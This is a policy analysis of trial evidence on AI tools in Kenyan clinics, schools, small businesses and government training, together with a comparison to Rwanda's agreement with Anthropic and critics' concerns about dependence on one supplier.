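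The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3 per cent in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7 per cent afterwards. Korom and colleagues treat the larger reduction as evidence for active rollout. Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also made the software faster and the alerts more reliable, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from coaching. A county that bought the software without paying for coaches might get a result closer to the first month's.

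Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which at least one part was marked red on its first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the AI Consult group and stayed roughly level in the other group. But the median visit took 16.4 minutes of the officer's time with the tool and 13.0 without it. For an officer who sees 30 patients a day, that difference would add about an hour and 40 minutes.

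Penda phoned patients about eight days after their visit, and fewer than four in ten answered. Among those who did, 3.8 per cent in the AI Consult group did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One death was of a baby in the AI Consult group who had low oxygen. The model had produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but this was in the first month, when the alerts did not always appear on screen.

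OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who graded the visits. Random assignment and blind grading protect against some bias, but a test by researchers with less at stake would be more convincing.

### The trial that followed patients

That test, a randomised trial of AI Consult, began four days after the first study ended. PATH (2025), a global health nonprofit based in Seattle, had announced the trial in March, and the Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The results came out on 26 June 2026 (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026).

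*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) describes a trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at all 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged the reported events.

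Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult. The adjustment probably changed which group did better because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients were in the AI Consult group and 401 in the control group.

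Even the adjusted difference of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 per cent to 1. A large benefit over two weeks is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

The written records improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel agreed with the record were 74 per cent higher for the diagnosis and 71 per cent higher for the treatment plan when AI Consult was used. There were no extra incentives to use the tool.

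But the trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, the misuse of malaria drugs, the diagnosis of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. Officers with the tool classed slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes, perhaps because the tool had already identified some as diabetic. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

Using the model cost about 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. These figures exclude the cost of building the software, supporting it and training staff. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the first study may be avoidable.

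The trial may have underestimated the tool's effect. Some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study, and they would have kept whatever they learned from it. Penda also audits its staff's work regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than in a weaker clinic.

### Why fewer errors need not mean healthier patients

The doctors who graded visits in the first study read the notes but did not see the patients. If an officer examined a child's ears but did not write it down, the graders could count that as an error. A tool that reminds the officer to record the examination removes the error without changing the child's care. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history and examination, where missing notes matter most. Better note-taking is a less convincing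 explanation for the drop in wrong diagnoses and unsuitable medicines.

Many primary care patients also recover even if the clinic makes a mistake, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold. In the first study, more than half of visits without the tool had a treatment error, while in the trial only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one treatment error in 50 leads to a failure. Preventing 72 errors per 1,000 visits would prevent one or two failures, far too few for a trial of this size to detect.

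Other harms take longer than two weeks to appear. Untreated high blood pressure may cause a stroke years later, and resistance from overused antibiotics can harm people who never visited the clinic. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credited AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. The tool may have made an enormous difference to that family, but such cases are too rare to change an average over 14 days.

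Patients' reports of seeking care elsewhere could make a clinic look worse for prescribing more carefully. In the first study, 7.9 per cent of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere because they expected a medicine and did not get one.

### When the tool is wrong

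AI Consult's first version gave harmful advice fairly often. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) covers 1,469 visits between July and September 2024. A panel of doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8 per cent), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the officer's first notes contained a risk that was completely gone after the AI review, so the tool probably did more good than harm, though not by a comfortable margin.

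Penda's own staff had audited 100 outputs from that version and found none unsafe. At the panel's rate, they would have found about eight. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for what counts as harm.

The newer version did better, though on a somewhat different measure. Agweyu and colleagues had the Kenyan panel review 1,000 red alerts from the trial, and the panel rated 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases, so getting clinicians to use good advice well is still a problem.

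A green tick can also give false reassurance. Korom and colleagues found diagnostic errors in 20.5 per cent of the visits in which the tool's last check of the diagnosis was green. For treatment, the figure was 33.6 per cent.

### Text messages for pregnant women

PROMPTS, a free text-message service from the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, gives advice directly to patients. It sends pregnant women and new mothers information and appointment reminders in Swahili or English, and they can text questions back. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues tested the service in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (2025). At the time, AI sorted the questions by topic and urgency, and the service answered about 86 per cent automatically and passed the rest to trained staff.

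The researchers randomly assigned 40 health facilities in eight counties, nearly all of them public, and recruited 6,139 pregnant women in late 2021. At half the facilities, women were invited to join PROMPTS. The invited women could name 2.04 signs of labour on average, compared with 1.81 in the other group, and answered 71 per cent of questions about danger signs in pregnancy correctly, compared with 67 per cent. Slightly fewer of them reached the facility less than two hours before giving birth. Routine visits, newborn care and check-ups after birth also improved a little.

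Vatsa and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in whether women sought care for danger signs, such as heavy bleeding or a baby who would not feed. Seeking care matters more than naming the signs correctly. The women reported their own behaviour, and the trial was too small to show whether fewer mothers or babies fell ill or died. It also tested the whole service, including reminders, which may have had more effect than the AI.

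The AI in that trial was not a modern language model. Jacaranda completed UlizaLlama, its own model for health questions in Kiswahili, in 2024, according to IDRC, a Canadian research funder that helped pay for it. The Global Health Network describes the model as open-source. Kenya's AI strategy proposes a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in local languages. Any ministry considering Claude for this should test it against UlizaLlama.

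### Anthropic's health work and Kenya

Anthropic does not appear to have announced a health project in Kenya, even after its November meeting with the health ministry. Its agreement with Rwanda does cover health.

Health in low- and middle-income countries is the largest part of Anthropic's $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation. The partners plan to build tests of how well AI handles health tasks, and tools that connect Claude to other systems. They also want to help health ministries use data to spot outbreaks and decide where to send staff and supplies. Their plans for clinics are less definite, since they will "explore" how AI can support health workers and patients. The announcement names no Kenyan project.

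The foundation is separately paying for AI in Kenyan clinics. Gates Foundation's *AMREF Health Africa* (2026) lists an August grant of $3,694,404 over 35 months to Amref, a health organisation based in Nairobi. The grant is meant to help health workers adopt AI tools in primary care. The entry doesn't name an AI company, so the grant could bring Claude into Kenyan clinics, but it could just as well pay for tools that use OpenAI's models, which researchers have already tested there with Gates money.

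### What a pilot with Claude would have to measure

Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult to work with any model, so Penda could switch to Claude fairly easily, but the results for GPT-4o would not carry over. Current versions of Claude are far more capable than GPT-4o and might catch more errors, but a model that reasons for longer may answer too late. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. A public clinic may have more errors to prevent than Penda does, but it may lack good electronic records or the time to deal with alerts.

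Once the clinic had met the legal rules on patient data, a pilot could start with Claude reviewing real notes without showing the officers anything, as AI Consult did for the comparison group. Kenyan doctors would then count the dangerous mistakes it caught, the ones it missed, its false alarms and its harmful suggestions. They should also grade another company's model blind on the same notes. This stage would also measure the clinic's own error rate.

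If the silent stage went well, half the officers, chosen at random, would start to see the alerts. The pilot would then need to measure:

- how often officers follow good advice, and how often they follow harmful advice
- how long visits take, and whether patients wait longer
- the full cost per visit, including software, training and coaches' pay
- at least one change in patients' health that better decisions could plausibly cause during the pilot

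The last measure is the hardest to choose. If AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, a study would need well over 30,000 patients to confirm it under the trial's assumptions. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a study of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000. A pilot in two or three clinics would have far too few patients for either. It could instead follow people with high blood pressure for six months and check whether their readings had fallen, a measure that depends less on clinicians' notes.

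The pilot should also compare clinics that get coaching with clinics that get only the software, because a county would have to keep paying the coaches. Researchers not paid by Anthropic should choose the main outcome before the pilot starts. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. If it took the same view of a tool built on Claude, the health ministry or county would have to write these requirements into its own agreement with Anthropic.

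## Schools, skills training and the civil service

Education is the other sector the Joint Declaration names. Results are easier to measure in schools than in clinics, because pupils can take a test without the AI. In several African trials, pupils with AI tools learned more than pupils without them. The declaration's items on skills and the public sector could also bring Claude to workers and civil servants. Kenya already offers these groups plenty of training, but there is little evidence of what they can do afterwards.

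Neither the July priorities nor the reported text of the declaration names a school, course or employer that would take part.

### How many Kenyans already use AI

Any programme would reach people who have already tried AI. In mid-2025, 42.1 per cent of Kenyan internet users had used ChatGPT in the previous month, according to GWI, the polling firm that ranked Kenya first for recent AI use. If about 41 per cent of Kenyans are online, as the national strategy reported, that is roughly 17 per cent of the population. The share has probably grown since, but most Kenyans may still never have used a chatbot.

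Anthropic's Economic Index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country scores 1 when the two shares are equal. Nigeria scored about 0.2 in September 2025. Because the index covers only Claude, a low score may only mean that people prefer ChatGPT. If Kenya's score rises after the declaration, more Kenyans will be using Claude, but the index does not measure whether they have learned anything from it.

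Chatbots have also reached Kenyan schools without a national programme, Naliaka (2025) reported for Citizen Digital in *How AI is changing classrooms in Kenya as teachers, learners adopt chatbots*. Anthropic would compete there with Google, whose partnership with UNICEF aims to bring AI tools and training to millions of teachers and students in Kenya, Brazil, India and Pakistan, according to Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI*.

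### An adaptive app in Kenyan pre-primary schools

The main Kenyan trial tested an app from EIDU, an education company based in Kenya. The app runs on cheap Android devices, and its algorithms choose each child's next exercise from a fixed library, so it is not a chatbot. Children aged four and five take turns on two devices per classroom. Their teacher uses the same devices for lesson plans from Tayari, a structured teaching programme, and county officers visit to coach the teacher.

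EdTech Hub's *Digital Personalised Learning in Kenya* (2023) describes a randomised trial in 291 schools in Murang'a county from October 2022 to October 2023. EdTech Hub is a research partnership supported by UK aid, the World Bank and UNICEF. The EIDU schools had an app and a teaching programme, which the control schools were to receive after the trial. By May 2023, children's scores on a test of early reading and number skills had risen by 17.3 percentage points in the EIDU schools and 11.1 in the control schools.

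To compare trials that used different tests, researchers usually divide such a gap by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. The result is called an effect size. In Murang'a the gap was 6.2 points and the SD was about 15, which gives an effect size of 0.425 SD. With a typical spread of scores, an effect of 0.25 SD would move a pupil in the middle of the class past about 10 in every 100 classmates, and an effect of 0.5 SD past about 19. The median effect in trials of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries is much smaller, at about 0.10 SD.

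EdTech Hub reports an effect of 0.534 SD by the end of the trial. This is a large effect, but most of it had appeared by May. In *How is AI Disrupting Teachers’ Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?*, Adam and Lester (2026) note that gains slowed in the second half and suggest that the app's content may suit children less well over a longer period.

The researchers tested 2,885 children at the start, but their final results cover about 2,000. That loss would bias the result if, for instance, more of the weaker children had left the EIDU schools than the control schools. The trial also tested the app and the teaching programme together, so it cannot show how much the algorithms contributed.

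A separate experiment suggests that the personalisation algorithms may not have contributed much. Sun, Major and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of different personalisation algorithms on literacy and numeracy*, randomly divided 1,509 Kenyan classes, with 6,479 pre-primary children, into three groups. One group used an algorithm that chose exercises to keep children engaged, another used one that chose exercises to raise their scores, and the third followed an order set by experts. After three weeks, all three groups did equally well on the final test, although the algorithms did affect how fast children moved through the material. Three weeks is a short time, but regular practice and better lesson plans could explain much of the gain in Murang'a.

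Murang'a's result matters for Anthropic because EIDU already has the access to public schools that a new supplier would need. According to The Life You Can Save, a nonprofit that recommends charities, EIDU had about 790,000 learners in 10,500 public schools by 2025 and 39 Kenyan county governments as partners. EIDU has also built a generative AI tool that finds gaps in pupils' learning and writes 15-minute tutoring plans for small groups. *An AI-powered Structured Pedagogy Program’s Impact on Student Learning and Teacher Productivity*, from the research network J-PAL, describes a Kenyan pilot of this tool and a possible randomised trial to follow, but gives no results. No completed trial of a chatbot tutor in Kenyan schools appears to exist yet, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere in Africa.

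### Chatbot tutors in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Ghana

In June and July 2024, students in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, stayed after class to study English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs. A teacher gave them an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep them on task. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank paper (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), found that the program raised scores on the final test by 0.31 standard deviations. But that test included questions about AI and digital skills, which the control group had no particular reason to know. The effect on English alone was about 0.24 standard deviations.

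The most convincing result is that students from the programme scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their schools' ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year's work and which the researchers did not set.

The trial also has serious weaknesses. The control group got no after-school lessons, so some of the gain may come from extra hours of English. Only 759 of the 1,328 students in the lottery took the final test, 64 per cent of the programme group and 50 per cent of the control group. De Simone and colleagues checked this and concluded that the missing students could not account for the gain. But the overall effect fell to 0.16 SD when they left out the largest school. In a World Bank blog post, *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, members of the team acknowledge that they cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the teachers, prompts and classmates.

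They also project that a full school year of sessions would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, which would be extraordinary. The projection assumes that later hours help as much as earlier ones, and the slowdown in Murang'a is a reason to doubt that.

Google avoided the problem of extra hours in a trial of its own product in Sierra Leone, which ran from October to December 2025. All the classrooms had the same number of maths lessons, and their teachers had the same training. In half the classrooms, teachers used Guided Learning in about half of their lessons. This mode of the Gemini chatbot asks questions instead of giving answers. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), pupils in those classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. A separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests, which makes the result more credible.

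Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress. This is less impressive than it sounds, because pupils in many poor countries learn very little in a normal year.

*Effective and scalable math support*, by Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, reports a trial in Ghana of Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp. The trial assigned whole schools to use Rori or continue as usual, and Adam and Lester give the effect as 0.36 standard deviations. It included only 11 schools, so a few good head teachers could have influenced the result. Rori now runs on Claude, so it is the closest of these tools to something Anthropic could offer Kenya, but the trial dates from 2024 or earlier and did not test current Claude models.

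| Country and tool | Pupils | Time with the tool | Comparison group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, EIDU's adaptive app | About 2,000 aged 4–5, in 291 schools | One year, on two shared devices per class | No app and no structured teaching programme | 0.53 SD |
| Nigeria, Microsoft Copilot | 759 tested at the end, in 9 schools | Twelve 90-minute sessions in six weeks | No after-school programme | 0.31 SD overall, 0.24 SD in English |
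| Sierra Leone, Gemini Guided Learning | 1,763 enrolled, in 48 classrooms | 12 hours planned over eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | 0.26 SD |
| Ghana, Rori | About 1,000 in 11 schools | Two 30-minute sessions a week | Ordinary maths lessons only | 0.36 SD |

These trials support running a pilot in Kenya, but probably not promising gains this large, because short, closely supervised projects often do better than permanent ones. In 18 middle schools in the US state of Tennessee, pupils had an AI tutor during their usual remedial maths sessions for two years, but seldom used it. The tutor raised their scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about as much as practice on the same website without the AI.

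### Why stronger pupils gain more

In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Google's figures imply that a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil one standard deviation below it gained only about 0.06. Stronger students also gained more in Nigeria, as did those from better-off homes, perhaps because many poorer students had hardly used a computer. A Kenyan programme could therefore raise the average score while leaving the weakest pupils further behind.

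By contrast, Adam and Lester describe two adaptive apps in India, Chimple and Mindspark, that helped the weakest pupils most. Both apps decide what a child should practise next, whereas a chatbot leaves much of that to the pupil, who has to know what to ask and notice when an explanation has not worked. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials in a university course, calls this the "judgement burden" and predicts that stronger students will benefit most where students have to make these judgements themselves. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the Indian and African trials also differed in subject, length and pupils' age, so they are not a clean test of it.

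Pupils can also use a chatbot to avoid learning. In a Turkish experiment that Adam and Lester cite, students who had practised with GPT-4 did 17 per cent worse once they lost access than students who had never had it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a more encouraging American experiment, in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay. On a test taken without AI a week later, those who had been allowed to use it scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50 per cent. The gains lasted for students who had asked the AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the main result, because students chose how to use the AI and few relied on it entirely.

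How the teacher and the software present the tool seems to matter. In Sierra Leone, requests for direct answers fell from 25 per cent of pupils' questions in the first week to 10 per cent in the last (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). A Kenyan pilot should test pupils without the AI and repeat the test a few months later.

### Devices, connections and language

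The Nigerian researchers chose schools that already had computer labs, but still had to cope with power cuts, internet failures and students who could not create accounts. In Sierra Leone, two pupils shared each tablet or computer. At that ratio, a Kenyan class of 40 would need 20 devices, compared with the two that EIDU uses. Free Claude credits would not pay for devices, electricity or internet access. Rori lowers the cost by using WhatsApp, which works on an ordinary smartphone with a weak connection, but someone still has to provide the phone.

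Language affects the choice of age group. Secondary students in Kenya learn most subjects in English, which current models handle well. Younger children are often still learning to read in Kiswahili, which small offline models handle badly, or in a mother tongue for which few AI tests exist. Four-year-olds who cannot yet read would also need a voice interface.

Anthropic could avoid some of these difficulties by starting with teachers, who need fewer devices and can catch mistakes before a child sees them. Rwanda's agreement includes Claude licences for teachers, and the partners reported their first-year results in November (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). But Adam and Lester found no rigorous evidence on whether AI teaching assistants work in basic education in poorer countries. A Kenyan trial of one would add new evidence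 if it measured pupils' learning as well as teachers' time.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Philip Thigo warned in August that training is of little use unless people can build something of economic value. The best Kenyan evidence on this comes from small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and randomly gave some of them an AI business assistant that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The rest received a standard business guide. The researchers tracked revenue and profit during the five-month experiment.

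Otis and colleagues found that, on average, the assistant made no difference they could distinguish from zero. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by just over 15 per cent with it, but those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8 per cent worse off. For a business that would otherwise have made 20,000 shillings a month, those changes would mean making about 23,000 or 18,400. The two percentages are less certain than the overall result because each is based on only part of the sample.

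The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the split to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. Suppose a woman who sells vegetables asks how to earn more, and the assistant suggests lower prices, a delivery service, advertising and better records. A trader with healthy margins might win customers by cutting prices, but one who barely covers her costs would lose money on every sale. An early draft of the study gave a different explanation, that weaker owners asked about harder problems. The researchers arrived at the later explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

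GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is an outdated measure of what AI can do. A current model could read a trader's accounts, ask about her margins and warn her against the price cut. That might help weaker businesses most, but nobody appears to have tested it in Kenya. The nearest trial, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025), studies Farmer.Chat, an assistant for farmers. Researchers registered the trial in October 2025 but do not seem to have published results.

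A skills programme under the declaration should record how each business was doing at the start and report results for the weaker ones separately, rather than judge success by the average or by how many people log in. Training could then focus on choosing between suggestions, where the owners in the trial seem to have gone wrong. A human adviser could review big decisions with the owners least able to absorb a loss.

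### Courses for public servants

Kenyan officials already have several ways to learn about AI. UNESCO published a framework of AI and digital skills for civil servants in 2022 and has supported a course for them. In 2025 the Kenya School of Government, the state's college for public servants, opened a regional centre for digital and AI skills with Microsoft and the UN Development Programme. By June 2026 the government and Microsoft were extending digital and AI training to all 47 counties (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Expands Microsoft Partnership to Scale AI and Digital Skills Training*). The counties run pre-primary schools and local clinics, where a project with Claude might well start.

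None of these programmes appears to have published results beyond the number of people it reached. Attendance figures and certificates do not measure whether officials write clearer letters after training, or whether they can spot an invented regulation in a chatbot's answer. Satisfaction surveys are not much better, because people often enjoy courses that do not change how they work.

Kenya could test quite cheaply whether the training works. If 400 officials applied for 200 places, the organisers could draw lots and train the rest six months later. Before that second course, both groups would do the same task, such as using an AI assistant to summarise a 20-page policy that the examiners know it tends to get wrong. Examiners who did not know who had taken the course would count the errors each official missed. A month or two later, the organisers could also check how long each official's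 office took to answer letters from the public.

### AI assistants in government offices

Britain has tested AI assistants on a much larger scale. In the last months of 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to about two and a half working weeks a year. But they estimated the savings themselves, and the trial had no control group.

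The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at a smaller trial of 1,000 licences over roughly the same period. Most users liked the tool. In timed exercises, people with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than those without it, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and made more mistakes. The evaluators, who reported in 2025, found no robust evidence that any time saved had made the department more productive.

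Today's models are much better with spreadsheets, so those results are out of date. But better models will not as easily turn saved time into better service. If one registrar must sign every title deed, clerks who prepare the papers in half the time will only add faster to the papers waiting for a signature. A Kenyan office that wants shorter waits should first find the step where files get stuck. Similarly, in the clinics, AI Consult's effect on clinicians' notes was much clearer than its effect on patients' health.

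Checking also takes time. If an official saves ten minutes by having Claude draft a reply, then spends eight confirming the fees and deadlines in it, the net saving is two minutes. Skipping the check would save the full ten, but a citizen may then travel to the office with the wrong documents. A pilot that counts only drafting time would favour officials who skip the check.

### Learning to use, build and assess

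The word "skills" in the declaration could mean using AI, building with it or assessing it. At the civil registry from the earlier example, a clerk might learn to use Claude to draft letters. A programmer might learn to build the assistant that answers visitors' questions, including the connection to the registry's records and the safeguards on personal data. Someone else might learn to assess the assistant by writing test questions, grading the replies and deciding whether it is good enough to open to the public.

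The clerk's training could take a day or two, and Anthropic could provide it to thousands of people, but it goes out of date soonest because products change every few months. The programmer needs months of practice and a real project. The assessor needs to know the registry's rules, enough statistics to tell a real difference from chance, and the evaluation skills that Kenya's AI safety institute is short of.

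A course on writing prompts would do little for the wider aim reported by Capital FM, which is to strengthen African capacity to develop, evaluate and govern advanced AI. Such courses could still take most of the effort, because a ministry can announce 10,000 trained users within a year, while training 50 good evaluators would take longer and attract less publicity.

Even programmers' training needs some care, because AI now writes much of the code. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in 2026, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Evidence from other jobs is mixed. Senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better work without it, but junior ones did not. In another experiment, adults with less education kept some of their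 gains once they no longer had AI.

A course for Kenyan developers could have them write and debug some of their code alone before handing the rest to Claude. In the final exam, each developer could have a day to find several faults hidden in an AI assistant someone else built. The organisers could give the same exam to people still on the waiting list and publish both groups' marks.

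## Rwanda's earlier agreement and the risk of dependence

Rwanda signed its agreement with Anthropic seven months before Kenya did, and by then it had an education programme with the company. Kenya can look at Rwanda's experience before negotiating its own programmes. Critics of the Rwandan deal argue that free access to Claude will leave the government dependent on one foreign company, and most of their arguments also apply to Kenya.

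### What Rwanda and Anthropic agreed

The partnership began in November 2025, when the Rwandan government, Anthropic and ALX announced a programme built around Chidi, a study assistant that runs on Claude. ALX is a company that trains young Africans for technology jobs, and it planned to offer Chidi to all of its more than 200,000 students across Africa. Anthropic describes Chidi as a "Socratic mentor" that asks students questions instead of giving them answers. ALX also teaches in Kenya, so some Kenyans had probably used Claude through Chidi before their government signed its agreement with Anthropic.

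*ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, from Rwanda's Ministry of Education, describes a separate course to teach up to 2,000 educators and a small group of civil servants to use generative AI for lesson plans and office work. Those who finished would get a year of Claude Pro, the paid plan for individuals, and government developers would get Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. TechArena (2025) reported that Anthropic would cover all the costs of running the model.

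The memorandum that Anthropic (2026) announced on 17 February runs for three years. It includes the earlier education programme and adds health and government software. Anthropic will support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and to reduce malaria and maternal deaths. The Government of Rwanda also lists newborn deaths among the aims. Developers across government get Claude, Claude Code, training and API credits.

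Neither side has explained what Claude will do about cervical cancer. It could help a ministry plan screening or find women who missed an appointment, but eliminating the disease depends mostly on vaccines, tests and nurses. Sofi (2026) points out in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government* that Rwanda had already set a target of eliminating it by 2027. If the country succeeds, it will be hard to tell how much Anthropic contributed.

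### What Rwanda had received by late 2026

ALX launched Chidi in early November 2025. When Anthropic announced the partnership later that month, students had completed nearly 4,000 learning sessions, and nine in ten users reported a good experience. That was about one session for every 50 ALX students, which is reasonable for a new tool. But these figures don't measure what students learned.

On 30 November 2026, Whitehead reported that ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda's government had presented first-year results for the education partnership. The education minister, Joseph Nsengimana, had promised at the launch to judge the programme by "measurable improvements" and expand what worked, according to TechArena. Meeting that standard requires a comparison group and an outside check of the figures. Tech Labari's *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative* describes a joint working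 group that documents the findings and helps shape national policy on AI in education, but the group's members come from the same three partners.

Neither Anthropic nor Rwanda appears to have published results for the health work or for the government developers.

### How Kenya's declaration compares

| | Rwanda | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Memorandum of understanding | Joint Declaration, an umbrella framework |
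| Duration | Three years | Not reported |
| Named goals | Eliminate cervical cancer; reduce malaria and maternal deaths | None reported; "locally relevant" uses in health and education |
| Resources | Up to 2,000 Claude Pro licences, Claude Code, API credits and training; no total value | None reported |
| Data terms | None announced | Kenyan law governs programme data; Kenya keeps authority over public data |
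| Published text | Summaries from both sides, but no full text found | Press reports only |

Rwanda's memorandum is easier to check than Kenya's agreement, because a citizen can ask in 2029 how many teachers received licences. Kenya's agreement has better data terms, at least as written, and Rwanda's teacher licences show why such terms matter.

Claude Pro is a plan for individuals. Anthropic's current comparison of plans lists model training on Pro as "opt-out", so Anthropic may train on a teacher's chats unless the teacher turns the setting off. The Team and Enterprise plans, which organisations buy, exclude training by default. Pro also lacks central administration and audit logs, so a ministry could not see whether its teachers were uploading pupils' marks. Rwanda may have negotiated stricter terms for its licences, but neither side has announced any. If Anthropic offers Kenyan teachers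 or nurses free accounts, Kenya should ask for organisational accounts.

### What the critics say

In Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?*, Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, said the announcement was about adoption "rather than building local capacity". Alayande called it a nice way of saying "market capture".

This is fair for the teachers' course, which trains people to use AI tools such as Claude, but less fair for the government developers, who could gain working software and more experience of building it. Neither group, however, learns to adapt or run a language model. In allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka describes looking in Kigali for someone to tune a model so that it sounded natural in Kinyarwanda. He found two people, both booked for the year. This is only one case, but it suggests a shortage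 of these skills that API credits will not fix.

Rwanda's own prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, has raised this worry. Whitehead (2026) reported in September, in *'A Market, Not a Participant'*, that he had distinguished between countries that take part in the AI economy and those that merely serve as a market for it.

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, argues that the memorandum may create dependence even though it is non-binding, because developers learn Claude Code and the health ministry designs its work around Claude. Sofi asks who would be accountable if Anthropic retired a model, changed its prices or handled data differently. The precedent is Huawei, which by Sofi's figure built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks. Some governments now find that equipment too expensive and too politically difficult to replace.

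The comparison with Huawei goes too far. Replacing a mobile network requires new equipment on thousands of masts, while developers can switch a well-designed program to another company's model with a few days' work. Sofi was also writing a month after the signing, when most of the dependence was still a prediction. The comparison is more useful on timing, since Rwanda has the most bargaining power before its ministries come to rely on Claude.

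Sofi is on firmer ground about accountability. No parliament, international body or civil society group had to review the terms before Rwanda signed, because no rule anywhere requires it for a commercial AI partnership. By contrast, an ethics board reviews a drug company's clinical trial with a health ministry, on behalf of patients who have no seat at the negotiations. Sofi does not accuse Anthropic or Rwanda of doing anything unusual, and wants three things from the African Union's work on AI governance:

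- disclosure when a company becomes part of a public health or education system
- standard terms on retiring models and keeping prices stable
- outside review before a public institution builds essential work on commercial AI

Secrecy also makes the critics' claims harder to check. Sofi writes that the agreement has no provision for what happens to Rwanda's health priorities if Anthropic changes its commercial strategy. That may be right, but Devex reported that the details had not been shared, so outsiders cannot confirm that the provision is missing.

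Kenya also signed its agreement without outside review, but several checks apply later, including the data protection assessment, open tendering and the High Court, which held up the US health deal for months. These checks mostly depend on a project using personal data or spending public money. A free pilot that does neither could avoid nearly all of them while still getting a ministry used to Claude.

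### How Anthropic and Rwanda defend the deal

Neither side seems to have answered Alayande or Sofi directly, but both had addressed dependence in their February announcements. Elizabeth Kelly said Anthropic was investing in training and technical support so Rwandans could use AI "safely and independently". Anthropic also promised "local autonomy over how new technologies are introduced". Rwanda stressed "strong country ownership" in its statement.

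Control over how a technology is introduced is valuable, but it is different from being able to switch to another supplier. One test would be to ask a Rwandan government team to move a working service from Claude to another company's model within three months, using its own staff. Success would be good evidence for Kelly's claim about independence. Neither side appears to have announced such a test.

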